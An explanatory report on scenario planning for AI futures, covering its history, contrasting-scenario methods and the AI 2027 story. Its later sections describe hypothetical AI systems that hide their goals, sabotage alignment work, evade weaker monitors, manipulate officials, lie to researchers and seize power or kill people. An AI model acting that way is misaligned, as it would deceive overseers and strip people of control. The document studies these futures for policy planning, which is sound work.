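# Scenario Planning for AI Futures: Writing Possible Paths, Testing Which Can Be Reached and Measuring Progress

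## What an AI scenario is and where the method came from

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict well. Its users write accounts of how events could unfold from the present and ask what they would do in each case. American military analysts used the method in the 1950s, and oil companies adopted it in the late 1960s. In the 2020s, researchers and governments began to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

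*The Use of Scenarios* (1967), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, gives the classic definition of a scenario as a fairly detailed account of a hypothetical chain of events that could plausibly end in the situation under study. A scenario differs from a forecast, which states how likely an event is by a given date, and from a plan, which states what somebody intends to do.

In a hypothetical case, a national tax office is considering letting an AI system answer taxpayers' letters. A forecast might be that there is a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, the system will send most replies without a clerk reading them first.

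A scenario might begin in spring 2027, when the system starts drafting replies and clerks approve each one. By autumn they approve nineteen in twenty unchanged. In 2028 the ministry needs to save money and drops the approval step. The system then misreads a new rule on pensions, and the mistake continues for four months because the clerks who would have caught it have left.

The office might plan to keep twelve clerks to check one reply in fifty, and to return to full approval if more than 2 percent of the checked replies are wrong.

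Anyone can score the forecast at the end of 2028, but it contains no reasons. The scenario will almost certainly not come true in every detail. It is useful because it shows the order of causes and, above all, the branch point at the savings decision, where a different choice would change what happens next. The plan in this case came from the scenario. Someone who had only the 60 percent figure would hardly have thought of keeping twelve clerks.

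According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), practitioners expect a scenario to be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand and challenging to what the organisation already believes. "Plausible" here means only that the events can happen, not that they are likely.

### Predictive, exploratory and prescriptive scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios address "What will happen?", exploratory ones "What can happen?" and prescriptive ones, which the paper calls normative, "How can a specific target be reached?" *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division in its review of 59 computing papers. It found about two such papers a year from 2015 to 2020 and fifteen in 2024. AI was the main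 subject of 21 papers, all but one of which appeared in 2022 or later. Among the best-known AI scenarios, AI 2027 (April 2025) is predictive, the UK government's AI Scenarios 2030 (June 2026) are exploratory and AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) is prescriptive.

Not everyone accepts that a prediction can be called a scenario. Kahn insisted that scenarios are not predictive devices, and Börjeson and colleagues admit that he and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have rejected this use of the word. Börjeson and colleagues kept it because so many practitioners use the word that way. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, describe scenario writers who avoid forecasting, and people who study probable and possible futures who often disagree with those who study preferred ones.

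Much of the disagreement about scenarios comes from mistaking one type for another. Suppose a critic of the tax office story objects that the ministry would probably keep the approval step. That is a serious objection to a predictive scenario, but not to an exploratory one, which requires only that the ministry could drop the step. Now suppose the author writes a prescriptive version, in which the ministry keeps the clerks despite the budget. The critic should then ask why a ministry short of money would do so, and whether the result is worth the cost. Readers who mistake these stories for predictions will find the author of the exploratory one alarmist and the author of the prescriptive one naive.

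Authors can easily exploit the same confusion by writing as if something will happen and then, when criticized, retreating to "it is only a scenario". Even an honest exploratory author has chosen one story out of thousands, and readers tend to remember the stories they have read. Barnett and colleagues quote the scholar Cynthia Selin's remark that scenarios are "always selective and political". So exploratory authors, too, should explain why the future they chose was worth describing.

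### Deep uncertainty

The usual argument for writing AI scenarios is that the future of AI is deeply uncertain, which makes forecasts unreliable. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: which model describes how the system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. In the extreme case, they cannot list the possible outcomes. An insurer does not face deep uncertainty about house fires, because it has good figures for how many houses will burn down, even though it does not know which ones.

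AI fits the description rather well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound similar.

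Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent. A research funder setting a budget in 2025 had no good way to tell which group to believe.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes propose asking how people can choose actions today that will fit their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Sarma and colleagues apply this idea to AI through a comparison with defence planning. Military planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They pick contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for.

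The argument has limits, because some numbers are still useful even when the overall picture is deeply uncertain. Sarma and colleagues themselves hold that trends in computing power and investment carry real predictive signal. A planner with a finite budget also can't avoid probabilities altogether, because preparing for one contingency and ignoring another involves a rough judgement of likelihood, even if nobody writes it down.

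### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Kahn turned to scenarios because his subject offered no experience to draw on. According to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*, he joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947 and planned for a kind of war that no one had ever fought. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Kahn thought scenarios could serve as artificial case histories where real ones were scarce, and that they forced analysts to consider details they would skip in an abstract discussion. He observed that when no particular set of details seems worth the trouble, analysts tend to examine none, even though a few arbitrary cases would teach them something.

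Critics replied that such stories might be so far from reality that they mislead. Kahn answered that nobody yet knows what that reality will be, and that the criticism could apply only to particular scenarios, not to the method. His answer is fair, but it doesn't explain how to tell a good scenario from a bad one. Kahn valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most plausible cases, since real history often looks implausible even in hindsight.

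The method passed from military planning to business through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise on the year 2000 that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. The historian Jenny Andersson found this in Wack's papers (*Ghost in a Shell*, 2020). At the time, Shell relied on a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) argued that such forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers come to trust them, and the forecasts then miss the large shifts that matter most.

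Wack's first attempts, for Shell's French company, were not much better. He combined two obvious unknowns, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios that gave managers nothing to act on. The scenarios improved when the planners separated what was uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. Wack compares the settled part to a flood on the Ganges. Anyone who has seen heavy monsoon rain fall on the upper river knows that the flood will reach the cities downstream within days.

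For oil, the planners went through the exporting countries one at a time, asking how much oil each had in the ground and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and a use for large revenues. If those with the largest reserves, such as Saudi Arabia, pumped as much as Western forecasts required, they would earn more than they could use, so they would do better to leave the extra oil in the ground. The planners concluded that the producers' own interests would lead to a shortage and a steep price rise, and that only the timing was uncertain.

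In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In the first, the oil supply was interrupted in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The second, in which oil kept flowing, was meant to show managers what they had to believe if they expected business as usual. One scenario in this second family, called "three-miracles", required huge finds in every oil region at once, producers content to run down their reserves for other people's benefit, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity.

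The embargo and the price shock came in the autumn of 1973, two years earlier than in the scenario. Shell's planners had seen the crisis coming, but the company as a whole had not prepared for it. In the months that followed, by Wack's count, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 scenarios. He concluded that planners should aim to change how managers see the world, and that a good document that fails to do this is "water on a stone". The 1973 set also included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption arrived five or fifteen years late. The planners used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

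By 1973, Wack's team at Shell regarded the disruption as certain and only its timing and size as unknown. This was largely a prediction, although Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Andersson treats the story of Shell's foresight as a myth that began with Wack's articles and grew among his followers. She argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence governments and to look for divisions among the producing countries. The most famous success of scenario planning is a single case, known mainly from the account of the man who ran the exercise. It shows well how careful reasoning about other people's interests can reveal a coming disruption, but it is rather weak evidence that scenarios improve a company's decisions.

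### "What 2026 Looks Like"

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is the best-known early AI scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote it for a workshop on short stories of the future and published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He argued that most stories are built backwards from an ending the author chose to make a point, whereas real events unfold forwards and serve no such purpose.

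In *What 2026 looks like*, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but shallow. Excitement peaks in 2023, when revenue is high enough to recover the cost of training within a year or so. By 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer, and in 2026 AI assistants begin to do serious economic work. AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into hostile territories. Kokotajlo expected events to diverge from the scenario quickly, and admitted that he kept some implausible steps because he could think of nothing better.

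Five years later, the journalist Clara Collier went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). They agreed that the story had done well on revenue, longer-running models and the year of the assistant. Most of the propaganda it predicted had not appeared, and new chip factories had taken longer than he imagined. Some events came earlier than in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, though the story had placed this in 2024, and that AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, though the story had placed this in 2025.

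This is an impressive record for a story written in 2021, but Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years and that his claims about chip factories were too vague to score properly. A story also becomes famous partly because it turned out well, so one success is little evidence of how accurate such stories usually are. Kokotajlo defends the method less for its accuracy than for what a writer discovers along the way. For instance, he thought to ask how chatbots would come to see themselves only because he had reached the point in the story where the question arose.

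The essay influenced a later work of a different type, the think tank CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which is a set of contrasting scenarios. CFG took early cues from the essay about which factors to follow, such as the supply of computing power.

### The AI terms that scenarios use

Most AI scenarios rely on a few ideas. The first is the time horizon, which measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, has a time horizon of nearly five hours.

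Longer time horizons matter most when the task is AI research itself. If AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, the next systems arrive sooner and can do more of that work. CFG uses the term "automated AI research and development" for the stage when AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast, so that a year of progress would take four months. Takeoff is a period in which this loop quickly raises capabilities far above human level. It may end in superintelligence, which is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

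The speed of a takeoff is among the most disputed questions in the field. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which the speed depends on how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how much more efficient training becomes. Under a wide range of assumptions, moving from AI that helps a little with research to AI that can do all of it took perhaps a few years, not decades. CFG also considered a far more abrupt case, in which half-automated research leads to superintelligence in less than a month.

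Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It gets harder as capabilities rise, because people can correct a system only while they can judge its work. CFG therefore asks whether anyone knows a method that keeps working after humans can no longer give accurate feedback. In many scenarios, the ending depends on whether someone finds such a method before takeoff.

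As of December 2026, AI already takes some part in its own development. Sarma and colleagues report that in February OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Time horizons had by then been growing exponentially, and METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was above even that trend. Chatbot use has also spread quickly. In Kokotajlo's story, hundreds of millions of people talked regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he told Collier that the real number was already in the billions.

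People who have to make decisions in this position face three questions. The first is what could happen. The second is which futures they can reach from here, and which of those are worth reaching. The third is how to tell, once events are under way, which scenario is coming true or whether their chosen path is going well.

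## Building a set of contrasting futures from key uncertainties

A single story cannot show the range of what could happen, so planners usually write several exploratory scenarios that differ on the most important uncertainties. Choosing which ones to write is hard because half a dozen unknowns can combine in thousands of ways, and few readers will get through more than ten stories.

### Two uncertainties and four stories

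Many workshops use a grid to choose which futures to write about. Participants list the forces that could shape their subject, pick the two they find most uncertain and give each two opposite outcomes. This produces four combinations, each of which can become a story. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified version of Shell's oil exercise, where the two uncertainties are whether the producers' cartel holds together and whether the Middle East stays at peace. War and a united cartel lead to an embargo, while peace and a divided cartel lead to continued growth. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a similar pair, the advance of AI and trends in talent.

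A grid is quick to make and easy to remember, which is very useful in a meeting of busy people. Its weakness is that the writer has to fit every other uncertainty into the four stories. If a planner crosses the speed of AI progress with the number of companies at the frontier, the grid doesn't determine whether AI systems obey their operators or whether businesses use them. The writer will decide both while drafting, perhaps without noticing, and may well give the same answers in all four stories.

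### How the UK government chose its scenarios

The method behind the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) handles more factors. The office, which advises ministers on science, hurriedly developed the scenarios in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted more than 70 experts.

The team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties, such as public sentiment and the supply of computing power, into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. The five were how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. Every scenario assumed the developments that seemed fairly certain, such as some further gain in capability and the continued lead of a few large companies. Wack had similarly separated what is uncertain from what earlier events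 have settled in his work at Shell.

For each critical uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For example, access could be limited mainly to large technology companies or open to many start-ups and open-source developers. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the office developed five of the 13 into full narratives, restoring the detail that the either-or choices had removed.

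The consistency check removed 19 combinations because they seemed implausible or incoherent. Eight more passed the check but were left out because the experts voted for others they found more diverse and interesting. A future's absence from the set is therefore no evidence that it cannot happen.

The Government Office for Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), keeps the method and many of the themes, and four of its five scenarios are based on the older set. After comments from reviewers, the team separated job losses from adoption, because AI's effect on employment is a different matter from how widely people use it. This gave six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale mark plausible limits for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a 1 for adoption means widespread use.

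### Checking pairs instead of whole futures

The elimination step comes from morphological analysis, a method that splits a problem into factors and examines how they can combine. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, trace the method to Fritz Zwicky's work at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. The user lists the possible values of each factor. A configuration combines one value from every factor and gives the bare outline of a possible future.

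*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives formulas for the size of the task. If factor *i* has *v*ᵢ values, the number of configurations is the product of all the *v*ᵢ. The 2026 scale has six factors with five levels each, so it has 5⁶ = 15,625 configurations. The number of pairs of values is the sum of *v*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ over every pair of factors *i* and *j*. Six factors form 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, for a total of 375.

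Checking the pairs removes most of the impossible futures, because two values that cannot coexist rule out every configuration that contains both. Each excluded pair rules out 5⁴ = 625 configurations, one for every combination of the other four factors. At a minute each, a group would need 260 hours to judge all the configurations but a little over six hours to judge the pairs. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) puts the typical reduction at 90 or even 99 percent. Checking pairs does not save time for small sets. The 32 combinations of 2023 involved 40 pairs of outcomes, so judging the combinations directly would have been less work.

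Some pairs of values fail because they contradict each other by definition. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters that Ritchey describes, a plan to build only in the largest cities contradicted a promise of equal shelter for everyone. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, as with a strategy of preventing earthquakes. Users may also reject pairs they find undesirable. This suits policy design but would defeat the purpose of exploratory scenarios, which have to include unwelcome futures.

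The 2026 report's notes on how its six uncertainties affect one another help identify combinations to rule out. One is adoption at 1 with job displacement at 5. At the lowest level of adoption, people use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with tight limits on what it may do alone. At the highest level of displacement, AI mainly replaces workers, and in large numbers. The Government Office for Science notes that significant displacement would require higher adoption, so this pair can be ruled out on empirical grounds. The office corrected one of its own scenarios for the same reason. Its 2023 scenario in which AI disrupts the workforce scored only 3 for use, but the successor scores 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread.

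Security at 1 can occur with adoption at 4, because people respond to how safe a system seems. The pair looks wrong at first, since few people would knowingly give important work to AI systems that evade human control and, according to the office's notes, secure systems attract more use. But insecure AI can spread quickly if it hides its aims, each incident looks like an isolated fault and an arms race puts those who delay at a disadvantage. The office's Take-Off scenario has this pair of scores. Ritchey's 2022 overview advises users to stay open to combinations that look implausible or just weird, since some turn out to be discoveries.

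Many pairs are less clear than these, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show that uncertainty. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) instead graded each pair from 0, for no consistency, to 3, for high consistency. The AI model Claude supplied arguments, but people chose the grades.

A group can also rule out too many combinations. Ritchey warns against banning a pair of values directly when they affect each other only through a third factor, because the double constraint removes futures that are possible. For example, less capable AI tends to displace fewer workers, partly because firms use it less. A group that banned combining low capability with considerable displacement because of this tendency would have excluded Open Frontier, one of the office's five scenarios.

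### The five scenarios of 2026

The office describes the following futures. A high score can indicate a bad outcome, such as a 5 for displacement, which means that AI replaces many workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress slows, and AI disrupts less than people expected |
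| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Freely available models come close to the best, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, people stay in charge of it and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Two US companies dominate, and UK unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system conceals its goals |

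Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most instructive scenarios to compare because their AI is equally capable. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. Wages rise and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new ones. Consumers then spend so much less that almost all the expected growth disappears. A finance ministry could not work out which of these scenarios to prepare for from a forecast of AI capability alone.

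Slow Burn shows how six scores become a story. AI progress slows after 2028, when computing power and good data on specialised work run short and existing designs reach their limits. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but skilled people are still better at setting goals, negotiating and finding new ideas. This is the lowest plausible level of capability, so capability scores 1.

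Also in 2028, the AI market falls. Many start-ups collapse, but large technology companies survive. UK growth slows for a while, but there is no recession. Developers shift their focus from new models to products and compete on price. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, narrow the gap with the best models. Access scores 3, the middle of the scale. The shift towards cheap products and heavy infrastructure favours China, which has plenty of energy and factories.

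The cuts in investment hold back safety research as well. AI agents sometimes delete their users' emails, and hostile states use persuasive agents to talk to voters before elections. But AI also helps defenders find and repair software flaws. Most of the damage stays limited, and this future scores 4 for security.

Finance, technology and professional services use AI well. Many other organisations hold back because they fear legal liability or because the public objects, and populist parties campaign against the technology. Adoption and displacement both score 1. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff in fields such as software, accountancy and customer service, while many office workers spend the day supervising several agents. Countries still compete and restrict trade in AI inputs, but strong cyber defences keep frequent attacks from escalating, so cooperation scores 3.

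The authors chose to include a market crash in Slow Burn, though the scores don't require one. Much of the story depends on the crash, because it connects the slowdown to cheaper AI, weaker safety research and the rise of China. Open Frontier has the same score for capability but attributes the slowdown to a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of computing power. Anyone who uses such a story should ask which events follow from the scores and which the author added to connect them. A plan that succeeds in Slow Burn only because of the crash has not been shown to work when progress slows for other reasons.

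This gap is typical of morphological analysis, which, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, produces an end state without the events that lead to it. Their program, Polyscene, searches for those events. The user defines the actors, what each can do and the rules that must always hold, such as that an embargo lasts only while the cartel is united. The program then finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce.

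Polyscene started with six countries as they stood in January 2021 and had a limit of five events. It put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war by January 2026. In a second test, on shipping, it found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. These results are encouraging, but the model's designers built it after the events and knew what it should find.

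### Yes-or-no questions and a single line

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents something like a two-by-two grid. Progress is either fast or gradual, and development is either dominated by one actor or spread among several. The report has five core scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, the endings diverge in 2027, when a leading company completes one last huge training run. If the run disappoints, investors leave and cheap, modest AI becomes part of daily life. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, a group of researchers breaks its safeguards and a wave of automated hacking follows.

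The grid helps readers find their way, but CFG built the scenarios using morphological analysis because two axes could not hold enough factors. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, leaving out those that mainly drive the others, such as a public backlash, and those that mainly follow from them, such as job losses. Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI has reached CFG's threshold for automated research, the threefold speed-up. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded many and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

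Questions of this kind are clearer than the UK scores. In 2030, two people could check whether CFG's threefold speed-up had happened and probably agree, but they might argue for a long time about whether adoption stood at 3 or 4. The drawback is that a 2.9-fold speed-up counts the same as no speed-up.

CFG also checked groups of three, since three outcomes can conflict even when every pair is compatible. It ruled out a world in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the American lead over China is under a year and no international agreement exists. Any two of these can occur together, but CFG assumed that all three could not, because companies lead AI development today, and an American company a year ahead of everyone would also be a year ahead of China. However, taken literally, the definitions also allow the leading developer to be a Chinese company, and CFG's rule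 excludes that world too.

Another of CFG's exclusions looks too strict. CFG ruled out an escalating arms race between the United States and China while AI cannot yet speed up AI research threefold, arguing that AI would probably not become a national security priority without such gains. But governments can race because of what they expect a technology to become. In the UK's Open Frontier scenario, which comes close to the excluded case, AI does not fully automate its own research, yet cyberwarfare, export controls and conflict in East Asia divide the world into two blocs.

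CFG removed some futures that it considered plausible. It left out the one in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, because cases of misuse matter more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. That is reasonable for a government preparing for attacks, but a government deciding whether to restrict open models needs the missing future too, because that is where restrictions would do the most harm for the least benefit.

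In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the intergovernmental organisation OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) base their four scenarios on just one uncertainty, whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In each scenario, they score AI on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, with 5 as roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. Because abilities may not advance together, they add variants such as an AI that does professional work but remains forgetful, or one that is highly capable only in digital settings. They also give reasons for and against the plausibility of each scenario, which is useful and missing from the UK set.

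The OECD paper can be concrete because its scenarios vary only in AI capability. In its stalled scenario, AI in 2030 has a time horizon of about four hours on software tasks. Concrete claims can also fail quickly. The UK report gives a time horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. Varying only capability also leaves open who controls AI, whether firms use it and what happens to jobs. A labour ministry would have to add all of that itself.

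### Three disputable choices

CFG, Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) and the UK Government Office for Science all decline to say how likely their scenarios are. CFG considered assigning probabilities but decided that policymakers would do better to take each possibility seriously. Hobbs and colleagues cite the uncertainty itself, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The Government Office for Science argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. Another reason, which it does not give, is that its scenarios overlap and the real future may contain parts of several or move from one to another, so there is no clear event to which a probability could refer.

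Readers will judge each scenario's likelihood even when none is stated. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, in effect giving slow progress almost no weight. The department may have been right, but nothing in the scenarios helped it decide. The office could give rough odds for single factors, such as capability reaching at least 3 by 2030, without giving odds for whole scenarios.

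The UK scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do, because a department that wants to test a retraining scheme, for example, needs a story in which the scheme does not yet exist. In 2023 the Government Office for Science excluded every largely favourable future as well, because most of its experts thought that reaching one would take government action. In the same report, the office acknowledged that it is implausible to imagine the government doing nothing until 2030.

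The resulting scenarios are rather lopsided. In Take-Off, the US government forms a partnership with its leading AI companies and China nationalises its AI sector, while the UK government lets unemployment pass recession levels without responding. The distortion is small for the arms race, which British policy could hardly stop, but large for unemployment and inequality in the UK, where the scenarios describe what would happen if nobody reacted.

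The rule also proved hard to keep. In 2026 the office added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. Its safety standards come from an agreement among allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, and public trust in AI rests partly on better public services, many of which the British state runs. The most favourable future in the set therefore seems to include British policy after all. A department that tests a new measure against it should first work out which measures the scenario already includes.

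The assumption that more capable AI brings more adoption is the weakest of the three choices. The office reasons that reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. This is sensible as a tendency, but the office treats it almost as a law in its five scenarios, where adoption is 4 or 5 whenever capability is 3 or more. The 2023 set included an exception, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. The office merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped on the dangers of advanced AI, so no scenario now combines powerful AI with little use.

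The office acknowledges that this combination is possible, and its own evidence suggests that the combination deserves a scenario. As of 2026, only about a quarter of UK firms use AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms do. The report also cites a study in which 90 percent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. Law can slow adoption too. In the earlier tax office example, AI might be able to answer every letter correctly by 2029 while the law still requires a clerk to approve each reply. The tax office would then still need nearly all its clerks, and none of the five scenarios would have prepared it for that.

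## Writing one detailed story, year by year

Writing a single story in full, instead of a set of contrasting futures, sacrifices breadth but lets the writer follow causes closely. Every event has to follow from earlier ones, and the writer has to decide who acts, when and why. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs. *AI 2027* came out four years after *What 2026 looks like* and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence and beyond.

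### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The authors wrote forwards from the present, one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021. Many times, they reached an ending, threw the draft away and started again. Starting over lets writers fix implausible steps, like some that Kokotajlo left in his earlier story. For instance, if the government in a draft still doesn't know about a dangerous AI by late 2027, the writers can go back and ask when officials would have found out.

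The first ending the authors finished describes a catastrophe. They then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off in October 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, the hopeful ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. The authors recommend neither ending, but the hopeful one deserves less weight as a prediction because they worked partly backwards from the outcome, as Kokotajlo had accused most authors of doing.

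They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They also pay $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page.

### The story and its two endings

In the story, the AI agents of mid-2025 are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and focuses on AI that can do AI research, hoping to stay ahead of its American rivals and of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 is making the company's algorithm research 50 percent faster. China responds by merging its companies' AI research into one project, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2.

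In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help invent a way for AI to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. This makes the next model, Agent-3, more capable, but people can no longer read its reasoning. By September, Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. Its training rewarded success far more than honesty, and its goal has become more research and more influence, with little regard for the rules OpenBrain tried to teach it. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team put the chance of this particular goal at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

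Weaker AI monitors find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the work of aligning its successor. A whistleblower tells the press, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would switch the outcome.

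In the race ending, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and carries on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 soon advises most senior officials and convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same claim about America in Beijing. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs that made it. Its robots fill one special economic zone after another, and in mid-2030, when people become an obstacle to further growth, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

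In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the memory shared by copies of Agent-4 and brings in dozens of outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then returns to models that reason in readable English. The first, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without the researchers noticing. By reading its thoughts, they learn how to give its successor the right goals. The delay costs OpenBrain its lead, which it recovers because the President has handed it most of the computing power of its American rivals. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 under a committee of executives and officials, and a treaty with China follows. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years brings down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly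 controls.

For a year or two after the vote, the two endings look almost the same in the news. In both, the economy booms, displaced workers are surprisingly content, and the superpowers build robot armies and then make peace through an AI called Consensus-1. The endings differ in whether the American AI has the goals its developers intended, which the public can't see.

The story also depends heavily on the invention of March 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if AI still reasons mostly in honest English when it automates AI research, people will notice misalignment far more easily and the story becomes more optimistic. Discoveries like this justify writing in so much detail, because scoring safety from 1 to 5 would not have led anyone to ask what form an AI's reasoning takes.

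A detailed story also makes it easy to change a premise and see what follows. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals that are one month behind, whereas the other companies in the original were three to nine months behind. The new story also revises the assumption that OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after finding it misaligned.

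### How a research multiplier shortens the calendar

The plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

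The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, date the takeoff by estimating the time between four milestones. A superhuman coder does the programming for AI research better than the best human, 30 times as fast and in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at AI research. The last milestone is superintelligence. For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or extra computing power. They then use a rising multiplier to shorten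 that time.

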